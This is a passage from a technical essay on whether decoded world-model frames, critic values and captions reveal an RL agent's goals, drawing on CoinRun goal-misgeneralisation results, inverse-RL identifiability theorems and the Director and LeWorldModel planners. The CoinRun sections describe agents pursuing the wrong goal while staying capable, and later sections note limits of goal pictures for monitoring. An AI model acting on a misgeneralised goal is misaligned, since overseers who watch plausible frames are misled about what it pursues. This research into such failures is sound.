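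A viewer could also use changes in the printed value to choose which frames to examine. If the estimate falls sharply when the player steps towards a ledge, something in that state lowers the predicted reward.

The actor does not use the critic's value as an input, so the value would still not be the reason for an action. The critic rates a state, assuming the current actor keeps choosing the actions, so its value does not compare one action with another. To compare them, an engineer would have to try each possible first action in the world model and compute the return. The results would indicate which action further training should favour, and it would be informative if the actor favoured a different one. But the agent does not make this comparison when it acts.

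Two easy changes would improve the value display. DreamerV3's critic outputs a probability distribution over returns, and the value is its average. A value of 5 could mean a certain return of 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10, so the display should include the distribution. In Dreamer 4, the value also depends on the task, and the same frame can have a different value for each of the 20 training tasks, so the display should name the task. An investigator could then change the task while keeping the frames and actions fixed to see how much the value changes.

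Even with these additions, a viewer would not know which future events the value stands for.

### Two routes with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) studied this problem in Q-learning agents. Such an agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and normally takes the action with the highest value. Unlike Dreamer's actor, it compares values when it acts.

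In their example, the agent starts in state s₀ and makes two moves, without any discount. Action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, and neither earns anything. In s₁, a₀ then earns 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, a₁ earns 2 and a₀ earns 1. The best route through s₁ and the best route through s₂ both end with a reward of 2, so

Q(s₀, a₀) = Q(s₀, a₁) = 2

Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent will take. Yau and colleagues derive a theorem from this example, which states that when several optimal policies exist, no method applied after training can use the values to determine which future the agent expects. They conclude that this information has to be collected during training.

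For this purpose they add a second table, the belief map H, which the agent learns alongside its values. For each action in each state, it holds the number of times the agent expects to reach every other combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest value there. The term 1₍s,a₎ is a table with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. This is the ordinary Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward.

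If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a) throughout training. In the two-route example, the map for a₀ contains one visit to s₀ and one to s₁, and the map for a₁ contains one to s₀ and one to s₂. Both maps give a value of 2, but they show different routes.

Subtracting one map from another shows which expected visits differ between two actions. Yau and colleagues did this for a simulated taxi fetching a passenger. At one point, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good, so ties like the one in the example occur in trained agents. When a Q-learning agent has no tie, the difference between two maps can support a reason claim, because it breaks down the values that the agent compares.

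### When the learned expectation and the simulation disagree

A seemingly simpler approach is to run the agent forward and watch what happens. Yau and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simplified game of blackjack. The player held 7, the dealer showed 5, and the player took another card. They used one well-trained agent and another that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and played worse.

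The second agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust (exceeding 21), so the agent stopped drawing cards too early. A forward simulation deals cards with the true odds, so it shows the early stopping but not the false expectation that caused it. A caption of the simulated games could accurately describe the agent's play as cautious but could not explain the caution.

The simulation and the agent's belief map can also differ when the agent has learned well. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the simulation follows the same path each time it starts from the same state. But the agent received only coarse categories for position, speed and angle, which were not enough to predict that path exactly, so its belief map spread over many possible futures.

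### What the theorem means for Dreamer

The theorem applies to fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. The proof requires an exact tie between optimal policies, which values learned by a neural network will rarely produce. It also concerns only a single value in isolation. In the two-route example, someone who has the full table of values and knows where each action leads can't tell which action the agent will take first, but can see that if it starts with a₀, it will take a₀ again, because 2 is more than 1.

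The underlying difficulty arises even without a tie. A value of 2 could stand for one reward of 2 or two rewards of 1, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone.

Unlike a bare value learner, Dreamer has a world model and an actor that can continue from any state. An engineer can roll the agent forward, decode the frames and read off the predicted reward at each step. This recovers much of what is lost according to the theorem. But the blackjack result is a reason not to treat such a rollout as the content of the critic's value. DreamerV3's critic learned from stored experience and from rollouts by earlier versions of the actor and world model. Training also pulls it towards a slowly moving average of its own past versions. As a result, its value may reflect rewards that no longer appear in a fresh rollout.

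One can check for this by running many rollouts from the same state, summing the discounted predicted rewards in each, and comparing the average total with the critic's value. Agreement would support the claim that the rollouts show the events behind the value. The rollouts would have to be long, since under constant reward the first 231 steps account for half the value. DreamerV3's predictions may not stay reliable for that long. In tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, they left the true path within 30 steps on the pole-balancing task.

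A belief map could also be built for Dreamer, but without a guarantee of exact consistency. Yau and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails for deep networks, which start from random weights, and that their method works best on problems with few dimensions. They suggest recording the expected occurrence of concepts people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of raw states.

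In Minecraft, the critic's value could naturally be broken down by the 12 rewarded items. A display could show the expected discounted reward from each item, such as logs, planks or iron ore, and these should add up to roughly the critic's value, apart from small rewards for changes in health. A viewer would learn far more from this breakdown than from a single total. But it would explain only the critic's estimate. To explain the actor's choice, one would also have to show that the actor had learned to follow that estimate.

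### The reply from reconstruction

One argument for decoded frames is that DreamerV3's performance relies mostly on reconstruction, so the frames should contain much of the information available to the actor. Hafner and colleagues tested this reliance on 14 tasks, and the learning signals from reward and value improved performance further on only some of them.

But the same finding shows that a useful latent state can form largely without reward. The weights of the critic and the actor must then mostly determine which imagined scenes the agent values more. Two agents could share an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder but have learned to seek opposite outcomes, and the decoder would produce the same image from a given latent state for both. Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is a separate problem, which the game CoinRun illustrates.

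*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* adds more recent evidence from robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into movements, proposes 50 actions. A small second policy learns to correct them five at a time, using rollouts in the world model's latent space. On a set of long simulated tasks, the second policy improved more when the world model was trained with an image decoder than without one.

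They also compared three ways of training the world model, all with a decoder. The policies succeeded in 61.4, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent of trials, and the accuracy of the decoded images rose in the same order. This fits the defender's case, but the three versions differed in how they learned to continue from their own predictions, so better predictions could have improved the images and the policy independently.

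The same paper cites a contrary result from LeWorldModel, another latent world model, which planned better without a decoder. The researchers suggest that planning benefits from a compact state containing only what matters for the task, while learning a policy and its values benefits from more detail. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the reply based on reconstruction is stronger for Dreamer, which learns a policy, than for systems that search for actions at decision time.

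In a further test, the researchers decoded each predicted state and gave the pictures to the VLA, which then proposed new actions. This worked worse than continuing with the original 50. The researchers suggest that the original proposal was already a good guide and that decoder errors made the VLA's new proposals worse. A decoder can therefore improve a latent state during training and still produce pictures that are a poor basis for choosing actions.

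### Small objects that decide the outcome

Some of the small objects that a decoder can neglect determine what a Minecraft player can do next. For example, an icon may show whether the player has the iron needed for the next tool. Dreamer 4's encoder and decoder are trained to reduce the squared error over all pixels, along with a measure of perceptual difference. Its Minecraft images have 360 × 640 pixels, or 230,400, and an icon 16 pixels square covers 256 of them, about 0.11 per cent. If the decoder drew every pixel of the icon wrong by half the brightness range and the rest of the image perfectly, the squared error would be the same as if every pixel in the image were off by about 4 brightness levels out of 255, which few people would notice.

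Hafner and colleagues report that inventory items in Dreamer 4's generated video are sometimes unclear or change over time. They did not establish the cause. The pixel error may have given the icons too little weight, or the transformer may have predicted the wrong latent state.

The Cup Catch experiment by Burchi and Timofte is stronger evidence because it measured the effect on behaviour. With driving videos in the background, DreamerV3's performance dropped to the level of random actions.

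Dreamer can retain small objects. After 200 million frames of Pong, in which the player must track a tiny ball, DreamerV3 scored 20, one point short of the maximum. After only 400,000 frames, it scored −4. Hafner and colleagues note that individual pixels may matter in games with static backgrounds, and they put only weak pressure on the latent state to simplify so that it could retain such details. Small objects are therefore more likely to be lost when the background moves or training data are scarce.

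When the ball is missing from a decoded frame, the latent state may lack it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. A probe for the ball's position can help tell which. If the latent state lacks the ball, the actor cannot respond to it.

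## CoinRun: the same frames under two different goals

A decoded frame can show every object correctly without showing what the agent is trying to reach. CoinRun, a simple platform game, is an example. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin.

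The CoinRun agent had no world model or decoder, so it had no imagined future to decode. Applying the result to decoded frames therefore requires a thought experiment in which the same agent has an accurate world model and a VLM captions its rollouts.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the right-hand end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

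Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays capable in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

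The actor had learned to go right, so reaching the end wall doesn't describe its goal either. When the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic, however, had learned to associate the wall with high value. Its value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it.

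The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That is accurate for ordinary levels, but the permeable wall shows that the actor was not pursuing that location. A viewer who saw the critic's value alongside the frames would probably have made the same mistake.

In another task, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where a caption of its play might reasonably read "the agent collects a key to open a chest". In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The words "to open a chest" in the caption would therefore have been a guess about why the agent collected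 keys.

### Two rewards with equal returns

The ambiguity is easy to reproduce with two reward functions:

- R_coin pays 10 when the character touches the coin, and 0 otherwise.
- R_end pays 10 when the character reaches the spot beside the end wall, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that either event finishes the level, and that the end is 100 steps from the start. In the altered level, the coin sits on a ledge 40 steps from the start, and the character can pass underneath without touching it. A reward of 10 at step T gives a return of 10γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount. Langosco and colleagues used a γ of 0.999.

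| Level and route | Return under R_coin | Return under R_end |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, run to the end | 9.06 | 9.06 |
| Training level, fall into a pit | 0 | 0 |
| Coin moved, climb to the coin | 9.62 | 0 |
| Coin moved, run past it to the end | 0 | 9.06 |

In all 100,000 training levels, the coin sits beside the wall, so the two functions give the same reward at every step of every possible route. A training algorithm that receives only these rewards cannot distinguish the functions, and the goal the agent learns depends on which features the network picks up most easily. The correct values are also the same under both functions on these levels, so an accurate critic would not help a viewer tell the two goals apart.

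Suppose two agents share a world model, but one pursues the coin and the other pursues the end of the level. In a rollout from a training level, both run right, jump the same gaps and touch the coin. A VLM would probably write "the character runs to collect the coin" for both, because coins are prizes in this sort of game. That caption would be wrong about the second agent's goal, even though the frames were accurate.

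More rollouts from training levels would not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two goals after seeing a rollout τ are

P(R_coin | τ) / P(R_end | τ) = [P(τ | R_coin) / P(τ | R_end)] × [P(R_coin) / P(R_end)]

If each training rollout is equally likely under both goals, the first ratio on the right is 1. Someone who starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the coin will still have those odds after a thousand rollouts.

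Behaviour can still show that an agent has some goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing how well a path fits a range of goal-directed agents with how well it fits a range of policies without goals. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how low.

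### What behaviour can establish about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its theorems limit what any viewer could learn from frames, because a rollout shows at most what the agent would do.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always takes a best action, and a reward that depends only on the state. As Oh writes out in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

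Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′ and V is the value of following π. In words, no other action leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every state then has the value zero. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that picks the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly. The rule is a reasonable preference, but the behaviour itself does not support one choice over another.

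Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that also receive a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, so an observer learns more than which action is best. Cao and colleagues assumed that the observer knows these probabilities exactly, along with the environment's dynamics, the discount and the weight λ of the bonus. They proved that any function v of the state can still be the agent's value function. For each v, exactly one reward produces the observed behaviour:

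f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent constraints on them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state's value. Yau and colleagues showed that a value does not always determine the expected future, and here behaviour does not determine the value either.

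The formula also implies that the policy and the value function together determine the reward. Printing the critic's value beside the frames could therefore help, but only if the actor and the critic have learned the same goal, which they had not in CoinRun.

Cao and colleagues also prove that if two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. However, observers learn nothing about rewards in states that the agents cannot reach.

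Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much the reward can vary in such cases without changing the agent's behaviour. They assumed finite, fully observable environments, unlimited data and an agent that follows the assumed decision rule exactly. For an optimal agent, the rewards in unvisited states only have to be low enough that leaving the usual path is not worthwhile. An agent that sometimes tries every action reveals more about its rewards, but those for unreachable transitions can still take any value. No sequence of actions in a CoinRun training level moves the coin to a ledge, so random exploration there would not reveal which goal the agent has.

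Skalse and colleagues also show that any reward that fits the data can usually be used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, so the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. A caption with the wrong goal can therefore support good forecasts on training levels but fail when the coin moves.

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treated behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. They proved that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always outputs π, whatever the reward, meets this condition.

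Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual preference for simple explanations does not rule out such a planner, because the planner and its paired reward are together hardly more complex than the policy itself. An agent that greedily maximizes a reward also behaves exactly like one that greedily minimizes the negative of that reward, and the two explanations are about equally simple. This argument is less formal than the theorem, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. If it holds, observing the agent in more environments may not determine its reward either.

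So even moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't prove that the agent had no interest in coins. It might pursue coins but fail to recognise one that isn't beside a wall, as Langosco and colleagues mention. Probing the agent's network for the coin's position would provide evidence on this.

The theorem matters less when engineers can inspect the planner, as they can with V-JEPA 2-AC, which searches for actions that lead towards a goal photograph. The problem remains for a trained actor such as DreamerV3's.

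### Moving the coin inside the world model

The best reply to the thought experiment is that an engineer can start the rollout from a picture of a level with the coin on a ledge, rather than from a training level. If the rollout is long enough to reach the ledge, an agent that pursues the coin will climb, and one that pursues the end of the level will run past. The frames are then evidence of which goal the agent has, because the two goals lead to different frames.

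Such tests can give orderly results. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and 96 had one goal followed by another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

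They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose in pairs they had held back. The scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.73 per cent of the time, although training had never rewarded consistent choices of this kind. An agent's behaviour in a moderate number of altered levels can therefore help predict its behaviour in others.

The agents' choices would have been hard to guess from their latest training goal alone. After training on a new goal, an agent was still drawn to features of its earlier one. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

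A test on an altered level also has to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that plays badly. If the character falls into a pit, its route is weak evidence of what it was pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by also scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, which training never rewards. Scoring low on the intended goal and high on the suspected one suggests misgeneralisation.

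The engineer also has to think of the right alternative goals. Moving the coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from "reach the end of the level", but distinguishing "reach the wall" from "go right" required a wall the agent could pass through. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) suggests stating possible desires explicitly and measuring how well each explains recorded behaviour. It warns that without such checks, explaining an opaque agent becomes anthropomorphism.

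The larger problem is that a world model trained only on levels with the coin at the right may be unable to represent any other kind. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes this failure with an unfamiliar maze. The encoder and decoder can reproduce the agent and its goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. This error is present before the model predicts any steps, and the rollout then continues in the wrong maze.

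The same thing could happen with a moved coin. If the engineer places it on the ledge, the encoder might map the picture to the nearest familiar level, and the decoded character would then run to a coin beside the end wall. The caption "collects the coin" would seem to confirm the coin hypothesis in a test designed to challenge it. The engineer could catch this by comparing the first decoded frame with the original picture. The same paper also describes rollouts that look plausible but don't depend on the actions supplied, and those would show nothing about the actor's choices.

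Automatic checks may miss a relocated coin. *MEND* (2026) defines a hallucination as a predicted state that the environment could not reach from the current latent state. If the encoder has already put the coin back beside the wall, every later prediction can be reachable from that mistaken state. Predicted rewards can also be wrong. In a small constructed example from *Deep SPI* (2025), a policy leaves the paths in the world model's training data, and the model predicts a reward of 20 where the true reward is negative.

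One remedy is to freeze the encoder and the actor and train only the dynamics model and the decoder on levels with the coin elsewhere. Training the whole agent on these levels could change the goal that the test was supposed to reveal, because a Dreamer agent's actor learns inside the world model. In CoinRun, changing 2 per cent of the levels was enough to alter what the agent pursued. The remedy works only if the frozen encoder registers a coin on a ledge, which a probe could check.

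With a game, it is simpler to run the agent in the altered level itself, as Langosco and colleagues did. Imagined tests are most useful where real ones are dangerous or expensive, for example with a robot working near people. But recordings of those situations are likely to be scarce, so the world model is least reliable there.

A better world model makes the test more trustworthy, but it does not correct the agent's goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent uses a learned model to plan for the wrong reward, more accurate predictions help it pursue that reward more competently.

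### Reading intention from a human hand

Psychologists and philosophers have argued over a similar question about people. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod illustrated it with Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who make the same movements with a scalpel, Jekyll to treat a patient and Hyde to hurt a victim. If the movements are identical, an observer cannot tell from them which man is holding the scalpel.

*The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) argues that intentions often become visible in movement. People grasp a bottle slightly differently depending on whether they are about to drink or pour from it. *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) found that observers used a few of these differences to detect the intention, and detected it more easily when those differences were stronger. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions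 From Subtle Kinematic Features*, 20 observers correctly classified 74 per cent of the grasps before drinking and 73 per cent of those before pouring, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

The effect is fragile. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* reports that adults could not tell the intentions apart in more natural scenes. It adds that the observers Cavallo and colleagues tested had failed to do so on the full set of movements, even though the movements contained usable differences. *Doing It Your Way* found that some people's movement styles are harder to read than others'.

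This is consistent with the Jekyll and Hyde example. A grasp can reveal that someone is about to pour because pouring and drinking require different grasps. On CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end take the same route and earn the same return, so the two goals don't require different movements. Two trained agents might still happen to jump slightly differently, but a VLM would need examples of agents with known goals to learn which way of jumping goes with which goal.

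## Director and LeWorldModel planners: latent subgoals turned into pictures

The CoinRun agent's goal was implicit in its weights, so Langosco and colleagues had to infer it from behaviour. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, an agent that produces explicit goals while it acts. One part of the agent gives another part a latent state as a subgoal, and the world model's decoder can turn that state into a picture. The picture therefore shows something the agent's next actions depend on, unlike a rollout that an engineer runs from a trained DreamerV3.

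### How Director sets a goal

Director builds on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and represents each situation as 1,024 numbers. It adds three components:

- The goal autoencoder compresses a latent state into a short code and expands a code back into a latent state.
- The manager chooses a new code every eight steps.
- The worker receives the current latent state and the expanded goal, and chooses an action at every step.

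The code has eight slots, and each slot takes one of eight values. The manager therefore chooses among 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, codes, which is much easier than setting 1,024 continuous numbers. The autoencoder expands the chosen code into the goal g, and after each step the worker receives the reward

r = (g/m) · (s/m), with m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)

where s is the new latent state and the bars stand for a vector's length. The reward is 1 when s equals g, and it falls as the two vectors differ in direction or length.

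The manager learns from the task reward and a smaller bonus for states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, which tend to be new to the agent. It earns nothing when the worker reaches a goal. In the standard version, the worker never learns from the task reward, so the manager's goals have to direct it towards the task. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version whose worker received some task reward. That worker can pursue the task reward in ways its goal doesn't specify, so a picture of the goal explains less of what it does.

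### What the decoded goals looked like

The researchers decoded the goals in several environments and compared them with the agent's behaviour.

| Task | Decoded goals | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze: a four-legged robot must find and touch an object | A purple wall, then the object, then a brown wall behind it | Crossed the maze and stepped onto the object |
| Crafter: a survival game | An inventory with more wood and new tools | Collected wood and made a pickaxe and a sword |
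| Walker: a two-legged body must walk | A body leaning forward, both feet off the ground, above a shifted floor pattern | Stood up and walked |
| Humanoid: a human-like body must walk | An extended pose with open arms | Jumped forward |
| Pong | A higher score on the display | Outplayed the opponent |

A VLM could caption many of these pictures correctly. For example, it could caption the walker's picture "the goal is a forward-leaning body with both feet off the ground" and the Crafter picture "the goal is to have a pickaxe."

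Hafner and colleagues suggest that such pictures could help people audit failures, or intervene if they are monitoring the goals. In the ant maze, the agent acts 50 times a second and the manager sets a new goal every 0.16 seconds, or 375 in a one-minute episode. Someone monitoring them would need an automatic captioner or a way to select the goals that differ most from the previous ones.

### What the picture of a goal leaves open

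The decoder draws a whole scene even when only part of it matters. In Pong, the decoded goal is a full game screen, but the researchers interpret it as a request for a higher score. In a 3D arena where the agent had to collect good objects, the worker reached the balloons in its goals whether or not the wall textures matched those in the goals. A caption such as "the agent heads for the balloon by the striped wall" would include a detail the worker ignores.

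The manager cannot mark which parts of a goal are relevant, and Hafner and colleagues list masks for this purpose as future work. The manager also doesn't choose each detail of the picture separately. It picks one of eight values for each of eight slots, which amounts to 24 bits of information, and the autoencoder and decoder turn this into an image with 12,288 colour values. Much of the picture must therefore come from what these networks learned about typical scenes.

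The worker's reward may let it ignore some features. Suppose a goal has only two numbers, g = (5, 0). The states (3, 0) and (3, 4) both earn a reward of 15/25, or 0.6, so the second number makes no difference. If the reward were the negative distance to the goal, the states would earn −2 and about −4.5. Hafner and colleagues found that a distance-based reward worked substantially worse. They suspect this is because it forces the worker to match every number, but they did not test that explanation. Director's reward still limits how much the worker can ignore, because a state longer than the goal vector earns less. A zero in the latent state also doesn't create a blank area in the decoded picture that a VLM could skip.

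A picture also doesn't show whether the manager selects a state because reaching it is rewarded or because pursuing it produces useful movement. The humanoid is rewarded for walking, not for opening its arms. The manager learned to set the open-armed pose as a goal because the worker jumps forward when trying to reach it. "The agent wants to open its arms" would describe the goal picture correctly but give the wrong reason for it. In the ant maze, the last goal shows the brown wall, but the reward comes from the object in front of it. Hafner and colleagues interpret the wall as a target that makes the robot step onto the object.

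The manager gets no reward for a completed goal, so a goal that the worker never reaches can still be the best choice. An engineer could check this by recording how close the worker gets before the goal changes and how much task reward the worker earns on the way.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent planner, *LAGO*, which predicts five latent subgoals from a written instruction and replaces them at every planning step. Its cost function measures how close a planned route comes to each subgoal and gives later ones less weight, so that near subgoals act as targets while distant ones only guide the direction. A caption that presented all five as stops on a route would therefore be wrong.

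Some of a goal's content isn't visual. The walker's picture shows a body in mid-stride, but a still image cannot show its speed. Hafner and colleagues say the manager's goal probably also includes a high forward velocity, because latent states can contain velocities. They did not measure this. A probe trained to read velocity from ordinary latent states could be applied to the goals, although goals expanded from codes may differ from its training states.

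Memory raises the same difficulty, because Director's latent state also summarises earlier observations and actions. In the Pin Pad tasks, the agent must step on coloured pads in the right order. The researchers showed the activated pads in a strip at the bottom of the screen so the agent didn't need to remember them. Without that strip, a goal with two pads activated and a goal with three could look identical if the agent stood in the same place.

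### LeWorldModel and a decoder added after training

Director's decoder helped train its world model. Several planners from 2026 instead use LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which was trained without a decoder. Its encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers, one for every 784 colour values. Its predictor uses those numbers and an action to predict the numbers for the next image.

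Training minimises the prediction error plus a second term that spreads the latent states evenly in all directions. Without the second term, the encoder could give every image the same vector, and the predictor would always be right. The training data contain no rewards, and neither term measures how well the latent state could reproduce an image.

The planner receives a photograph of the goal, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, and searches for actions that minimise

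C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the last predicted latent state and z_g is the encoded photograph. Only the last state counts, so the planner has no preference between two routes that end in the same latent state. A caption of the frames in between may describe a detour that no part of the planner favoured.

To make these predictions visible, researchers freeze the encoder and the predictor, encode recorded images, and train a new network, the decoder, to redraw each image from its latent state of 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues' decoder starts with 196 learned vectors, one for each patch of the image, and uses the latent state to fill in the patches. The learned vectors are the same for every image, so they can store whatever rarely changes, such as the background.

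LeWorldModel's decoded rollouts showed recognisable scenes. In PushT, where a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into position, they followed the real movements of both objects. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, they showed the layout and the cube's movement but did not preserve the gripper's angle at longer horizons.

Probes helped explain the missing angle. The table gives the correlation between a quantity's true value and the best prediction of it that a small non-linear network could make from the latent state.

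| Quantity in the cube task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Position of the cube | 0.999 |
| Position of the gripper | 0.998 |
| Velocity of the arm's joints | 0.386 |
| Rotation of the gripper | 0.213 |
| Rotation of the cube | 0.164 |

A probe could recover little of the cube's angle from the latent state, so the decoder probably did not cause the angle to go missing. If a sharp decoded frame did show the cube at a definite angle, most of that detail would have to come from the decoder.

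LeWorldModel planned better without reconstruction, as noted earlier. When Maes and colleagues added it, success on PushT fell from 96 to 86 per cent.

LeWorldModel describes its decoder as reading the encoder's output before a final projection, while its planner compares vectors after that projection. If the projection discards a detail, the decoded picture can still show it, even though the planner never received it.

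### LePlanner's test for decoder error

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) avoided that mismatch by decoding the same vectors that the predictor produces. It replaces LeWorldModel's search with a trained network that outputs a plan of five blocks, each with five actions. The network runs the plan through the frozen predictor and revises it three times, using the predicted states and their distances from the goal.

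They call the decoder "strictly diagnostic", since no action depends on it.

They trained separate decoders for PushT and for TwoRooms, in which a dot must pass through a doorway. They compared each decoder's error with the error from using the same average image every time. This baseline is useful because most of the scene never changes. In TwoRooms, the average image has a mean squared error of only 0.00193, even though it doesn't show where the dot is.

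| Decoder and test images | Error of the average image ÷ decoder's error |
|---|---|
| TwoRooms, separate episodes | 324 |
| PushT, images held out from the stored data | 7.1 |
| PushT, 256 fresh images | 3.7 |

The held-out PushT images could come from the same episodes as the training images, which may be why the decoder did better on them than on fresh ones. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the PushT decoder is good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but that blur in its pictures is not evidence about the world model. A blurry PushT frame would therefore not support a caption such as "the agent is unsure where the block will end up".

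To separate decoder errors from world model errors, they compared three rows of pictures: the real images, the same images encoded and decoded, and the decoded predictions. They attribute any difference between the first two rows to the decoder, and the remaining difference in the third row to the world model.

In a TwoRooms example, the re-encoded images matched the real ones. The prediction was accurate for the first block of actions, but then the imagined dot stalled at the wall while the real one went through the doorway. The episode succeeded, with the dot 15.5 pixels from its target, within the 16-pixel tolerance. The caption "The agent will get stuck at the wall" would have described the prediction accurately but been wrong about what the agent did. Such frames can be hard for people to interpret too, as the figure's caption says the imagined dot stalls at the wall, while the main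 text attributes the error to the predictor crossing walls when it should not.

The comparison has two limitations. If the encoder drops a detail, the re-encoded image will lack it even with a perfect decoder. LeWorldModel's missing gripper angle is probably such a case, and researchers needed probes to detect it. The decoder may also draw predicted latent states less accurately than encoded ones, because it trained only on encoded ones. Bansal and colleagues reduce the second problem by also reporting the distance between the predicted and true latent states, which doesn't involve the decoder.

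Even an accurate picture of the plan can mislead if the agent never carries the plan out. An earlier version of LePlanner learned to reach the goal at the end of its five-block plan. When it replanned after every block, each new plan again put the arrival five blocks away, so the agent kept postponing it. It succeeded in 52 per cent of PushT trials, compared with 88 per cent when it executed the whole plan before replanning. The last frame of each plan would have shown the pushed block close to its target, and a VLM would have reported every time that success was imminent. The training objective caused the delay. After the researchers rewarded arrival at the time when the goal had occurred in the recorded data, success with replanning after every block rose to 94 per cent.

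### Blurry subgoals in a hierarchical planner

LeWorldModel's search becomes unreliable when the goal is far away. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Caselli, Massafra and colleagues added a second level that works somewhat like Director's manager. This level searches over macro-actions and predicts the states they lead to. Each macro-action is a list of 32 numbers that summarises up to 15 ordinary actions. The first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the original planner.

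On PushT goals 50 steps away, this lowered the planner's success rate from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. To find out why, the researchers trained a decoder to turn the subgoals into pictures. The pictures were diffuse, with no clear position for the block, and the states the agent reached matched them poorly.

Given LePlanner's warning about blur, these pictures alone would be weak evidence of bad subgoals. Two other tests support the diagnosis:

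- When the researchers replaced the subgoals with encoded images from later in the recorded episode, success rose to 73.3 per cent. The original planner could therefore follow good subgoals.
- They measured the error of the predicted states without the decoder. With macro-actions from real recordings, the error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions from the search, it was 0.347 and 0.011.

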